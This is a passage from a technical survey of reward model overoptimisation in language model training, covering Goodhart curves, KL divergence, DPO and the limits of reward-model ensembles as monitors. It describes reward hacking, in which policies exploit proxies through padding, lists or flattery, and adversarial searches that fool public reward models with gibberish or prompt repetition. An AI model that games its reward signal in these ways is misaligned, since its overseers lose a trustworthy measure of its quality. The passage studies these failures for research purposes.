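| 9 | 3 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 24 million | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The first reward model predicts true reward well at the start, and true reward peaks at 4 nats. The second predicts it poorly from the beginning but deteriorates slowly, and the peak comes at 16 nats. Reaching 16 nats with best-of-n sampling would take about 24 million responses per prompt, which nobody draws, so in practice the second curve would seem to keep rising.

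At 9 nats both policies have a true reward of 0.75. If both proxy rewards rise by 1.2 per unit of d, they reach 3.6 at this point, and the gap between proxy and true reward is 2.85 in both cases. On the proposed reading, the term with β accounts for 79% of the gap in the first case, and the shortfall in α accounts for 84% of it in the second. Two or three earlier points on the curve would be enough to distinguish the cases, but a single measurement at 9 nats would not.

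The reading also leads to a prediction about repairs. Suppose that developers split a training run into k rounds, each covering a distance d/k, and train a new reward model on fresh labels before each round. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the true reward for reinforcement learning is

k · (d/k) · [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Fresh reward models thus add βd·log k and leave the α term unchanged, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model has the same α. This agrees with the intuition that new labels on the policy's outputs help with unfamiliar responses but not with ordinary noise, though the part about noise follows from that assumption. The formula also implies that k rounds multiply the height of the peak by k, without limit. Gao and colleagues caution that the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds, and they did not run repeated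 rounds.

### Do α and β measure what they are supposed to?

The interpretation of the coefficients was a proposal. The link between β and unfamiliar outputs is plausible, but Gao and colleagues do not report measuring whether the responses that caused the decline were rare in the training comparisons.

True reward can fall even when the outputs are all familiar. In the earlier example with poor, good and flattering answers, the reward model scored the mediocre but flattering ones highest. The average true reward starts at 0.36, rises to 0.43 with best-of-2, and falls to 0.25 with best-of-8. At first, selection mostly removes poor answers, and later it mostly replaces good answers with flattering ones. This rise and fall is supposedly a sign of extremal Goodhart, but here the reward model misranks 18% of ordinary pairs, which a held-out test could have revealed.

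Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) show the same thing in a simulation with real text in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt, scored them with a trained reward model, and defined the true reward to match these scores except among the highest-scoring responses, where it fell as the score rose. Best-of-n produced the usual rise and fall in true reward. In one version, the disagreement affected only the top 5% of responses from the starting policy, which are far too common to be missing from a normal training sample.

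The coefficient α has a firmer basis. If the proxy's scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy under a KL penalty raises the average proxy reward by exactly √2·s·d over the starting policy. If the true reward for that prompt has a variance of one and is linearly related to the proxy with correlation ρ, its average rises by √2·ρ·d. Best-of-n achieves a little over nine tenths of this, so α is about 1.3ρ. By the earlier formula for normal variables, the invented values α = 1 and α = 0.4 correspond to accuracies of about 78% and 60% on pairs from the starting policy. Under these assumptions, a simple accuracy test gives the same information as α and takes much less work than measuring a curve.

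The shortfall in α is harder to interpret because it is measured against the slope of the proxy reward, which depends on the proxy's scale. Halving all of a proxy's scores halves its slope without changing which responses best-of-n selects. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies to match the gold model's confidence on validation data, so their comparison is not arbitrary, but others would have to do the same. Comparing α with the initial slope from optimising the gold model directly would be safer. Under the same normality assumptions, the ratio of those two slopes is ρ, whatever the proxy's scale.

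For reinforcement learning, the two coefficients do not separate cleanly. Since log 1 = 0, α in that formula is the true reward at a divergence of 1 nat, so it already includes any damage done by then. Changing the unit of divergence from nats to bits turns α into 0.83α + 0.15β, so α cannot represent noise alone. Gao and colleagues found that one value of α fitted the reinforcement-learning curves for all sizes of proxy, with only β falling as the proxy grew. They take the falling β as a sign that larger reward models are more robust, but the fit implies only that proxies of all sizes gave about the same true reward at 1 nat and that the larger ones did better afterwards.

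Their data are also weak evidence that two proxies with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size or how much data they were trained on. If this were generally true, a test on the training distribution would predict most of the curve, including the part attributed to unfamiliar outputs. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

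### Noise that ruins optimisation

When reward-model error is independent of true quality, optimisation raises the true reward steadily only if very large errors are rare enough. Kwa and colleagues studied such error in a simple form of optimisation that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. They assume that the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of the remaining responses returns to that of the starting policy, because almost every very high score then comes from a very large error, which is unrelated to quality.

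Suppose half of the responses are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the proxy is correct except that it adds an error of between 10 and 1,000 points to a random 1% of responses. Best-of-7 returns a good response 96% of the time, best-of-100 68% of the time, and best-of-500 50% of the time. The true reward rises and then falls even though the error is pure noise. The fall is not extremal Goodhart, because a training sample of 20,000 responses would contain about 200 of these errors.

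Independent errors can bring the average true reward back down to its starting level, though they cannot push it any lower. For the same error, a better response has a higher proxy reward than a worse one, so best-of-n gives it at least as much weight. A best-of-n curve that ends clearly below its starting level therefore shows that the errors are related to quality, with some bad responses scoring highly because of features they share. It does not show whether those responses were common or rare at the start. The inference is weaker for PPO, since an unstable training run can damage a policy in ways unrelated to the scores.

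Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. Because the public reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, they suspect that true reward declined in the experiments of Gao and colleagues because it was not independent of the error. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the public ones, or that a better search might have found heavy tails in the public models too.

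In one of their subtler examples of dependence, the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it is large for middling responses and absent for very good and very bad ones. Strong selection then favours middling responses that the reward model happens to overrate, and the true reward stops improving. Checking that a reward model is unbiased for good, average and bad responses would not reveal the problem.

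### What the first step reveals

Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four possible curves for best-of-n. The true reward may improve throughout, rise and then fall, decline at once, or fall and then rise, which they call "reward grokking". They state as a theorem that the curve changes direction at most once, but this needs a further condition, that the average true reward also changes direction at most once from low-scoring to high-scoring responses. If the random error in the example above is always exactly 10 points, best-of-n returns a good response 96% of the time at n = 7, 75% at n = 140 and 99% at n = 1,000. Beyond n = 140, the sample often contains several responses with the error, and the proxy picks the good ones among them. A single peak is therefore common but not guaranteed, and the true reward may rise again after it first declines.

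The start of a best-of-n curve is the most useful part for diagnosis, because it depends only on responses that the starting policy writes often. Best-of-2 samples two such responses and keeps the one the proxy scores higher. The average true reward changes by half the mean difference between the kept response's true reward and the rejected one's. An exploit that occurs once in 100,000 responses becomes at most twice as frequent. If its true reward is −5 and the average is 0.7, the increase lowers the average by less than 0.0001.

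An immediate decline in true reward therefore means that the reward model, on balance, favours worse answers among the starting policy's ordinary outputs, before optimisation has moved the policy towards unusual ones. In the example with good, padded and exploitative answers, the error on padding alone causes the initial fall, and correcting it turns the fall into a rise. A developer still needs to check the reward model's accuracy on the training pairs to rule out the mismatch described earlier.

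The size of a reward model's mistakes matters, and ordinary accuracy doesn't measure it. Suppose a reward model ranks 75% of pairs correctly, but the two responses differ in true reward by only 0.1 in those pairs and by 1 in the other 25%. Best-of-2 then lowers the average true reward by about 0.09.

The curve can rise at first even when the reward model has an in-distribution error. For example, the flattering answers make up 30% of the starting policy's output, yet true reward still improves with best-of-2.

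For best-of-n, developers can compute the curve without training a policy. Khalaf and colleagues score a fixed set of starting-policy responses with both the proxy and the true reward, then weight each response by how often best-of-n would select it. Their main experiment used 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with an established reward model as the true reward. They trained small proxies, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels reversed at random. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. They point out that when a proxy conflicts with the true reward at every level of optimisation, the best policy is the starting policy.

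People could never label ten million responses, but a few hundred pairs from the starting policy are often enough for the first step, if the labellers also rate how much better one response is than the other.

### What a nat of divergence buys

The horizontal axis measures how far the policy has moved, which is only loosely related to how hard it has been optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs much more divergence than best-of-n to improve or damage the true reward. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A PPO policy that has moved 10 nats may therefore be less overoptimised than a best-of-n policy at the same distance. Gao and colleagues advise against using KL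 divergence to compare methods.

Plotting true reward against proxy reward makes the two methods look more alike. In this plot, reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and true reward, but its true reward reaches a higher peak.

Even within one method, the divergence can rise without any change in quality. If the starting policy opens one answer in 1,000 with a certain polite phrase, and optimisation makes every answer open with it, the divergence rises by 6.9 nats. A small divergence can also be enough for an exploit to take hold, as in the earlier example with exploits and, at the extreme, in Kwa and colleagues' result on heavy-tailed rewards.

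Optimisation can also work through the prompt, where the size of a change does not predict its effect. Wahi describes a case in which revising a prompt raised a judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had led the system to adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary, but its precision in identifying defects did not change.

A KL penalty does not necessarily improve the curve either. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true reward depended only on the divergence the policy had reached, so the penalty worked like early stopping. At any given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy reward without measurably changing the true reward, which widened the gap between them. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. In their setting, a run with a penalty can look more exploitative than one without, even though its answers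 are no worse.

A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was better to begin with. But true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and true reward was nearly the same. This suggests that the location of the peak in these experiments depended mainly on the reward model, though two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

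### The same curve without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, train the policy on the preference comparisons themselves. DPO raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting policy. These methods have no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so we would not expect the curve to fall if exploitation of a frozen reward model were the only cause.

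The curve also falls with direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries against those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, win rates typically rose and then fell. Under loose constraints, the policies often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

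Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d fitted about equally well, and the best-of-n formula is also a quadratic in d. A good fit therefore doesn't show which optimisation method was used, let alone which kind of error occurred.

Rafailov and colleagues suggest a different cause. The policy in DPO defines an implicit reward, which is the weight of the KL penalty times the logarithm of π(y|x)/π0(y|x). The training data constrain this reward only on responses that someone compared. Suppose there are three responses and the data contain two comparisons, both between the first and second, with each winning once. The DPO loss is then minimal whenever those two have equal probability. A policy that splits its output evenly between them is optimal, but so is one that always gives the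 third response, because it gives the other two zero probability. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data.

This is a failure on unfamiliar responses, but it differs from exploiting a reward model that was fixed in advance. There is also no useful proxy curve to compare with the true reward curve, because the implicit reward, averaged over the policy's own outputs, equals the penalty weight times the KL divergence. For a fixed weight, it therefore rises linearly with KL divergence by definition.

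The implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs could not replace the curve, because it had little or no relation to win rates for DPO and SLiC, and the weak relation for IPO disappeared among models of the same size. Correcting for length did not remove the decline, so length was not the only cause.

### Tracking the two rewards during training

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tracked the proxy and true rewards throughout a training run on legal questions with yes-or-no answers, which a program can check. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, on a handwritten proxy that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses that gave an answer in the required form fell from 90% to 10.9%. The answer had to come last, but the proxy rewarded length beyond the 256-token limit, so responses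 often used up the limit before giving an answer.

They propose two running measures. The *Goodhart Divergence Metric* is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a moving window of recent responses. It should be near 1 for a healthy reward and drift towards 0 or below as the proxy fails. The *Regret Gap* at step t is

[p(t) − p(0)] − a·[r(t) − r(0)],

where p and r are the smoothed proxy and true rewards. The constant a converts true reward into proxy units. Sahoo and Shenk estimate it from the first 10% of training, as the slope of a line that predicts p from r, on the assumption that the two rewards move together in that period.

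That assumption excludes the immediate decline that would point to a fault in the starting policy's outputs. If the proxy rises by 0.2 while the true reward falls by 0.1, the slope is −2. When the proxy has later risen by 1 and the true reward has fallen by 0.5, the Regret Gap is 1 − (−2)(−0.5) = 0, so the run would look healthy even though the true reward fell throughout.

There is reason to worry about this in the legal experiment, where accuracy on a smaller test set of 84 questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. All three steps are in the first tenth of the 476-step run, when the two rewards were supposed to be moving together. Estimating the constant from labelled responses collected before training would avoid the circularity.

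The logged divergence at step 45 was only 0.00725 nats. By the bound given earlier, divergences this small would allow accuracy to fall by at most about 8 points between steps 15 and 45, but measured accuracy fell by 17. Either the log recorded a per-token average, which must be multiplied by response length to give the divergence used in this section, or much of the apparent fall was chance, which is possible with only 84 questions.

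The curve also depends on how true reward is defined. Sahoo and Shenk gave 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 test questions, this score fell only from about 0.10 to 0.04 while accuracy collapsed, because the model had replaced both right and wrong answers with no answer. A measure based on this score therefore barely shows the most serious change in the model's behaviour.

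The Goodhart Divergence Metric ended at −0.020 and the Regret Gap at 1.097. The final correlation alone can't show which failure occurred, because it ends near zero both when the proxy was never related to quality and when it lost that relation during training. In this run the correlation stayed near zero throughout, which suggests that the proxy never tracked correctness. A correlation that started high and then fell would point to exploitation under optimisation, provided that it was calculated among responses to the same prompt and that those responses still varied in quality. If nearly all of them fail in the same way, the correlation approaches zero regardless of how accurate the proxy is.

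## What does disagreement among reward models reveal?

Researchers need human labels or a gold reward model to plot a curve of true reward. Disagreement among reward models is easier to measure because it requires no new labels. It also doesn't require probabilities from the model that wrote the compared responses, which are needed to reweight old comparisons. Developers train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same comparisons, score the policy's outputs with all of them, and check whether the scores diverge as the policy trains. The reward models often differ only in their random seeds, which determine some of the initial weights and the order of the training data.

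### Why reward models come apart

Many reward models can fit the same finite set of comparisons. Suppose that longer answers in the comparisons nearly always contain more facts. One reward model may learn to score length and another to score the number of facts, and both will rank ordinary answers in the same order. If optimisation then produces long answers with few facts, only the first model scores them highly. Eisenstein and colleagues use the term "underspecification" for cases like this, where the same training procedure yields models that perform alike on the training distribution and differently elsewhere. Rising disagreement during optimisation therefore suggests that the policy has moved to outputs the comparisons did not cover.

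Developers can remove the free constant from each model's scores by subtracting that model's score for a fixed reference answer to the same prompt. The standard deviation of these differences across the ensemble is then a usable measure of disagreement.

Differences in scale between reward models can still distort their disagreement. Suppose five reward models are perfect except that they multiply the true reward by 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Their scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 when the policy's answer is 1 point better than the reference, and 0.42 when it is 3 points better. Disagreement has tripled because the policy improved, even though all five models still rank every pair of answers correctly. Developers can avoid this by rescaling the models to have the same spread of scores on the starting policy's responses.

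### Twenty-five reward models

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the idea with T5, an open language model from Google. They trained five versions from scratch at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Versions of the same size differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. For each task, they then fine-tuned every version five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models at each size. Two tasks used human comparisons, one of Reddit summaries and the other of chatbot replies. In the third, the models learned to judge whether a summary was factually consistent with its source.

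The 25 models were almost equally accurate on validation data. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, 69.2% on chatbot replies and 91.3% on factual consistency. Across all tasks and sizes, the standard deviation of their accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points.

The differences appeared when one model selected responses and the others scored them. For Reddit summaries at the largest size, the table shows how much the average score rose over that of a single random summary.

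| n | Rise according to the selecting model | According to models with the same pretraining | According to models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.48 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

When one reward model selected outputs, models with a different pretraining seed measured a smaller improvement than models that shared its pretraining. Given 16 summaries, two models chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared pretraining and 40% if they didn't, compared with 6% by chance. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore understates how much reward models can differ after training on the same comparisons.

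The reward models also disagreed more as reinforcement learning went on. Every 2,000 steps, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per prompt from the policy and calculated the rank correlation between the scores of each pair of reward models. The average correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak, and it was substantially lower for pairs with different pretraining. They concluded that disagreement tends to increase during alignment because the policy becomes tuned to the reward model used to train it.

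### Disagreement that optimisation did not create

The best-of-n results are weaker evidence of a move to unfamiliar outputs than they appear. As n grows from 2 to 64, the shortfall between the first and last columns grows from 0.15 to 0.53, but models with different pretraining show 76% of the improvement at every n in that range. In the other five combinations of task and size with human comparisons, this share falls by less than 4 percentage points. A constant share would result if two reward models had normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.76 on the starting policy's ordinary summaries, because selecting with the first model would then raise the second model's score by 76% as much at any n. Nearly all of this disagreement was present before selection, and selection amplified it.

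Reward models with equal accuracy can still disagree on the training distribution. Two models that each misrank 29% of pairs could disagree on anywhere from 0% of pairs, if they misrank the same ones, to 58%, if they have no errors in common. A developer who wants to attribute disagreement to optimisation first needs to measure it on held-out training pairs and on the starting policy's responses.

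The correlation may also have fallen during reinforcement learning because the policy's summaries became more alike, which lowers agreement between reward models just as it lowers accuracy on pairs of the policy's own summaries. If the variance that two models share fell to a quarter of its original value while their individual errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.76 would drop to 0.44. The measure above avoids most of this problem by comparing the policy's responses with a fixed reference answer.

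If the ensemble includes the reward model that trains the policy, disagreement will also rise even when no model has become less reliable, because training favours responses which that model happens to overrate. Measuring disagreement only among the other models avoids this problem. The effect should be small in the experiment of Eisenstein and colleagues, because one reward model belongs to only 24 of the 300 pairs among 25 models.

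*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence that individual errors grow. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model to label responses from a small policy, then trained ensembles of five proxy reward models with different random seeds. When they used PPO to optimise a policy against the average score of an ensemble of 44-million-parameter proxies, the variance among the members' scores almost tripled. If the members' errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, their deviations from the average do not depend on the average, so selecting for a high average leaves the expected variance unchanged. The rise therefore suggests larger individual errors on the new outputs, unless differences in scale between the members account for it.

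Coste and colleagues also repeated the experiment after reversing a quarter of the gold model's labels. The variance started much higher and rose by a factor of about 2.5. An ensemble trained on noisy labels can therefore disagree strongly before optimisation begins, so the increase in disagreement from the starting policy is more informative than its level.

*Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance in the reward models' scores from their average. In the runs with noisy labels, it held the increase in variance to about 20%. But training against disagreement moves the policy towards outputs on which the models agree, including outputs that they all overrate, so low variance afterwards is no longer independent evidence that the scores are right.

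### Disagreement about fixed and familiar pairs

Reward models can disagree even when no policy is being optimised. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) gave a single language model ten scoring layers and tested them on fixed pairs of responses from *RewardBench*. Their scores differed, which the paper attributes to real variation in what the models had learned. Some of those pairs may have been unlike the training data, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* that their reward models disagreed even about pairs they had been trained on.

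Researchers trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies, shuffling the data differently each time. For every pair, they subtracted each model's score for the rejected response from its score for the chosen one, then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten differences. The mean was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, so the models on average scored the rejected response higher even though they had been trained on the opposite label.

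Many of those labels are probably wrong. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, it agreed with the original label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the lowest mean difference, 54.4% of those near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 with the highest. They also trained new reward models on separate tenths of the data. Models trained on the two tenths with the lowest means did worse than chance on validation data, and reversing the labels in those tenths markedly improved the resulting models.

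However, Wang and colleagues identified the suspect labels by their mean difference. The standard deviation would not have singled them out, because it followed a U shape when the pairs were sorted by mean difference, with high values at both ends.

| Prompt | Kind of pair | Mean difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | Label probably wrong | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| An outdoor running routine | Near tie | 0.00 | 0.22 |
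| A singer's home address | Clear preference | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The spread is largest for the third pair, where the mean is nine standard deviations above zero and every model scores the same response higher. It is smallest for the near tie, where the scores give almost no guidance about which response is better. Sorting pairs from largest to smallest spread would therefore put the extreme scores ahead of the doubtful rankings.

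A negative mean also reveals only isolated labelling mistakes. A random wrong label can be detected because similar pairs with correct labels outnumber it. A mistake that most labellers share, such as a preference for padding, would produce a positive mean and go undetected.

### Does disagreement find the responses that are wrong?

Disagreement could still help a developer choose which outputs people should check, but only if the reward models tend to disagree most where they are most wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) measured the relationship between disagreement and error using small versions of DeepMind's language model Gopher. The members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model, but each had a different randomly initialised final layer and was trained on a different random half of the summary comparisons collected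 by Stiennon and colleagues.

Gleave and Irving took their labels from another reward model, trained on the full set of human comparisons, so that they knew the exact probability of every preference. Human labels would have mixed the models' errors with the labellers' inconsistency. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Even at 0.36, assuming a bivariate normal distribution, if we pick two comparisons at random, the one with more disagreement has the larger error only about 62% of the time.

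Gleave and Irving also trained reward models on the 4,096 human comparisons that produced the most disagreement within an ensemble. These models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons, though their predicted probabilities were well calibrated. Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model, and the later comparison of pretraining seeds supports this explanation.

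The relationship between disagreement and quality can be much stronger among extreme outputs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained two reward models on labels from a gold model. Among responses from the starting policy, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with gold score (−0.05). They then used reinforcement learning to search for responses that one reward model scored highly and the other rejected. Among these, the correlation was −0.70.

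The contrast is partly explained by the search method, Adv-RM, which trains a policy on the target model's score minus 8 to 12 times the second model's score, provided that the target scores the response above the starting policy's average for the prompt. When the models disagree widely on a response found this way, the second model has therefore nearly always given it a low score. On ordinary responses, either model may be wrong, and the size of the disagreement does not indicate which.

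Bukharin and colleagues applied the search to three leading public reward models. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward did not penalise gibberish in the middle of long answers, and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward gave high scores to text without punctuation. In human evaluations of 50 samples per method, the three models preferred the response that people considered worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively.

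These searches show that exploitable errors exist, but an ordinary training run may never reach them. In the gold-model experiment, Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy against the target for three times the number of steps that gave the best result. This policy produced successful exploits on about 8% of prompts, while Adv-RM did so on 99% or more. Many of the overtrained policy's answers were good apart from minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Before attributing a failure to an exploit found by Adv-RM, a developer would have to find the same pattern in the failed policy's outputs.

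### Faults that every member shares

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM cannot find a bad response that both reward models score highly. Averaging the models' scores does not remove such shared errors either. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for them by comparing the outputs of policies trained on five 770-million-parameter reward models with different pretraining seeds, and of a policy trained on the average of all five.

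On the chatbot task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training, roughly 50% of responses were lists for three of the five individual reward models and for their average. On the Reddit task, training on the average score roughly doubled the length of the summaries and of the longest passage copied from the post. The human comparisons favoured longer and more extractive summaries, but only slightly. Policies trained for factual consistency instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, and such summaries are harder to get wrong.

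The list result varies more than the others, because two of the five reward models did not produce the full rise. The three that share the error are still enough to shift the ensemble's average. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong way to responses far from the training data. If so, the ensemble will show little disagreement on the responses that a policy is likely to produce under strong optimisation.

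Their reinforcement-learning results roughly indicate how much damage comes from errors that ensemble members do not share. In one comparison on the chatbot task, they halved the KL penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025 with the smallest reward models. The quality of the policy's answers, as scored by a much larger reward model, fell by 1.38 points with a single reward model and by 1.46 with the average of an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed. It fell by 0.53 with an ensemble that varied the pretraining seed, so different pretraining removed more than half of the decline. The remaining decline suggests shared error, although the policies may not have moved equally far from their starting point.

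Coste and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about ensembles. With best-of-n up to n = 12,500, they saw no overoptimisation when they used the lowest score in the ensemble or penalised variance across its members. With PPO, they also needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. But their labels came from a gold reward model, so their experiments leave out one of the main sources of shared error, the biases that human labellers pass on to every member.

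The same limitation affects a simple check with two reward models. As Eisenstein and colleagues recount, Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data, used one to train the policy, and used the other only to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved further from its starting point. The second model was not trained on the comparisons that caused the first model's accidental errors, so its scores could reveal them. But both models relied on the same population of labellers and on base models trained on the same text, and any errors they shared as a result would have raised both scores. The gap between the two models' scores is therefore likely to be smaller than the gap between proxy and true reward.

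### Shared and individual error

Afrin and Shihab put the distinction into algebra. Suppose that reward model j overrates a response by c + u_j, where c is an error common to all J models and u_j is the model's own. Both average zero over the responses to a prompt, and all these errors are independent. Averaging the scores leaves c untouched but spreads the individual errors over J models, so the error of the average has variance

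Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Disagreement is the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean. The common error shifts every score equally and cancels when one subtracts the mean, which gives

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u).

The first formula includes the shared error, which optimisation can exploit, and the second doesn't. Two invented ensembles of five reward models show how misleading disagreement can be.

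| | Var(c) | Var(u) | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement | Equivalent number of independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared error | 1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| Individual error | 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |

The members of the second ensemble disagree ten times as much, but the error of their average has only a fifth of the variance. Adding more members would reduce that variance further, whereas in the first ensemble it could never fall below 1. The last column is the variance of a single member's error divided by the variance of the average's error. In the first ensemble, averaging five reward models gives only slightly lower error variance than using one.

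For best-of-n, Afrin and Shihab prove that the average score overstates the selected response's quality by at most √(2v·log n) in expectation, where v is the variance of the average's error. The bound ignores any constant offset for the prompt and assumes that the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. For n = 16, the bound is 2.4 points for the first ensemble and 1.1 for the second. A monitor based on disagreement would have flagged the second ensemble, even though the first has the higher bound.

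No statistic calculated from the scores alone can distinguish a real difference in quality from an error that all the reward models share. Suppose that all five reward models score lists 2 points above plain answers. Lists may really be 2 points better, or they may be no better and every model may have the same error. The scores are identical in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove the general version by taking any function h of the response that averages zero for the prompt, adding it to the true quality, and subtracting it from every model's error, which leaves every score unchanged. More reward models of the same kind, or more unlabelled responses, therefore cannot settle which case is real. Settling it requires outside evidence, such as human labels or an answer key, or an assumption about the structure of the errors.

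Low disagreement among reward models cannot rule out either error on the training distribution or exploitation under optimisation, because the models can share errors about answers like those in their training data as well as about new ones.

### Noise in the outside judge

Researchers often use a stronger reward model or a prompted language model as the outside judge instead of people. The judge's errors can then look like errors of the ensemble. If the judge reports the true quality plus noise η, the estimated error of each reward model becomes c + u_j − η. The same −η appears in every estimate, so it has the same form as a shared error. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the estimated variance of the ensemble average's error and leaves disagreement unchanged. With τ² = 1, the harmless second ensemble in the table would appear to have an error variance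 of 1.2, which is higher than the first ensemble's true value.

A proposed correction uses two outside judges. It measures the ensemble's errors against each judge separately, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors. Each judge's noise drops out of the covariance if it is independent of the other judge's noise and of the ensemble's errors. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single judge gave estimates of 0.871, 1.121 and 1.626 as its noise increased, while the two-judge estimate stayed between 0.622 and 0.623.

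The independence condition is hard to meet. Suppose both outside judges share the first ensemble's common error c, perhaps because they were trained on similar comparisons. Subtracting their scores then removes c along with the true quality, and the covariance is Var(u)/5, or 0.02, instead of 1.02. The more dangerous ensemble would then appear almost free of error. If the judges share an error only with each other, the estimate is too high instead.

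Audits of real reward models indicate that this is a practical concern. Afrin and Shihab used two outside reward models from different families as judges and compared their scores on eight candidate answers per prompt. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21, so the judges tended slightly to rank the answers in opposite orders. The estimated loss from the ensemble's choices, compared with the best available answer, was 4.0 according to one judge and 7.3 according to the other. Afrin and Shihab had confirmed their two-judge correction only in simulation.

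In the Adv-RM experiments, human and language-model judges disagreed about how often the attacks succeeded. Attacks on Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had a success rate of 83% according to people, 71% according to DeepSeek-R1 and 24% according to a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. Part of the difference arises because Bukharin and colleagues counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two responses. They also warn that the bad answers that fool the reward model may fool the language models too.

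Where an answer key exists, it can replace the outside judge. Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five reward models on GSM8K, with 32 candidate answers to each problem. The average of all five overstated the selected answer's score by 0.107 less than single reward models did, but the share of selected answers that were correct rose by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The policy got just 3% of its answers right, which left little room for better selection. In an earlier audit, four reward models from three families were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, although that estimate used a learned judge whose own noise would have made the models look more alike.

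## Did the preference data already favour the fault?

After a failed training run, the fault is often easy to name, such as padding, flattery or overuse of lists. If developers can detect it automatically, they can trace it back from the finished policy to the starting policy's samples, and then to the original comparisons.

### Three measurements

To trace the fault, the developers start with the comparisons in which only one of the two responses has it. Raters who were indifferent to the fault would have chosen the response with it about half the time. Next, the developers sample many responses to each prompt from the starting policy and score them. Within each prompt, they subtract the average score of responses without the fault from the average score of responses with it, which removes the free constant. Finally, they use the same scored samples to calculate how often best-of-n would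 return a response with the fault as n grows.

| Raters chose the fault | Average score of responses with the fault | Frequency under best-of-n | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the time | Higher | Rises from small n | Optimisation amplified an error in the labels |
| Half the time or less | Higher | Rises from small n | Optimisation amplified an error the reward model made in learning from the labels |
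| Half the time or less | Lower | Falls, then rises at large n | A few high-scoring examples of the fault take over |
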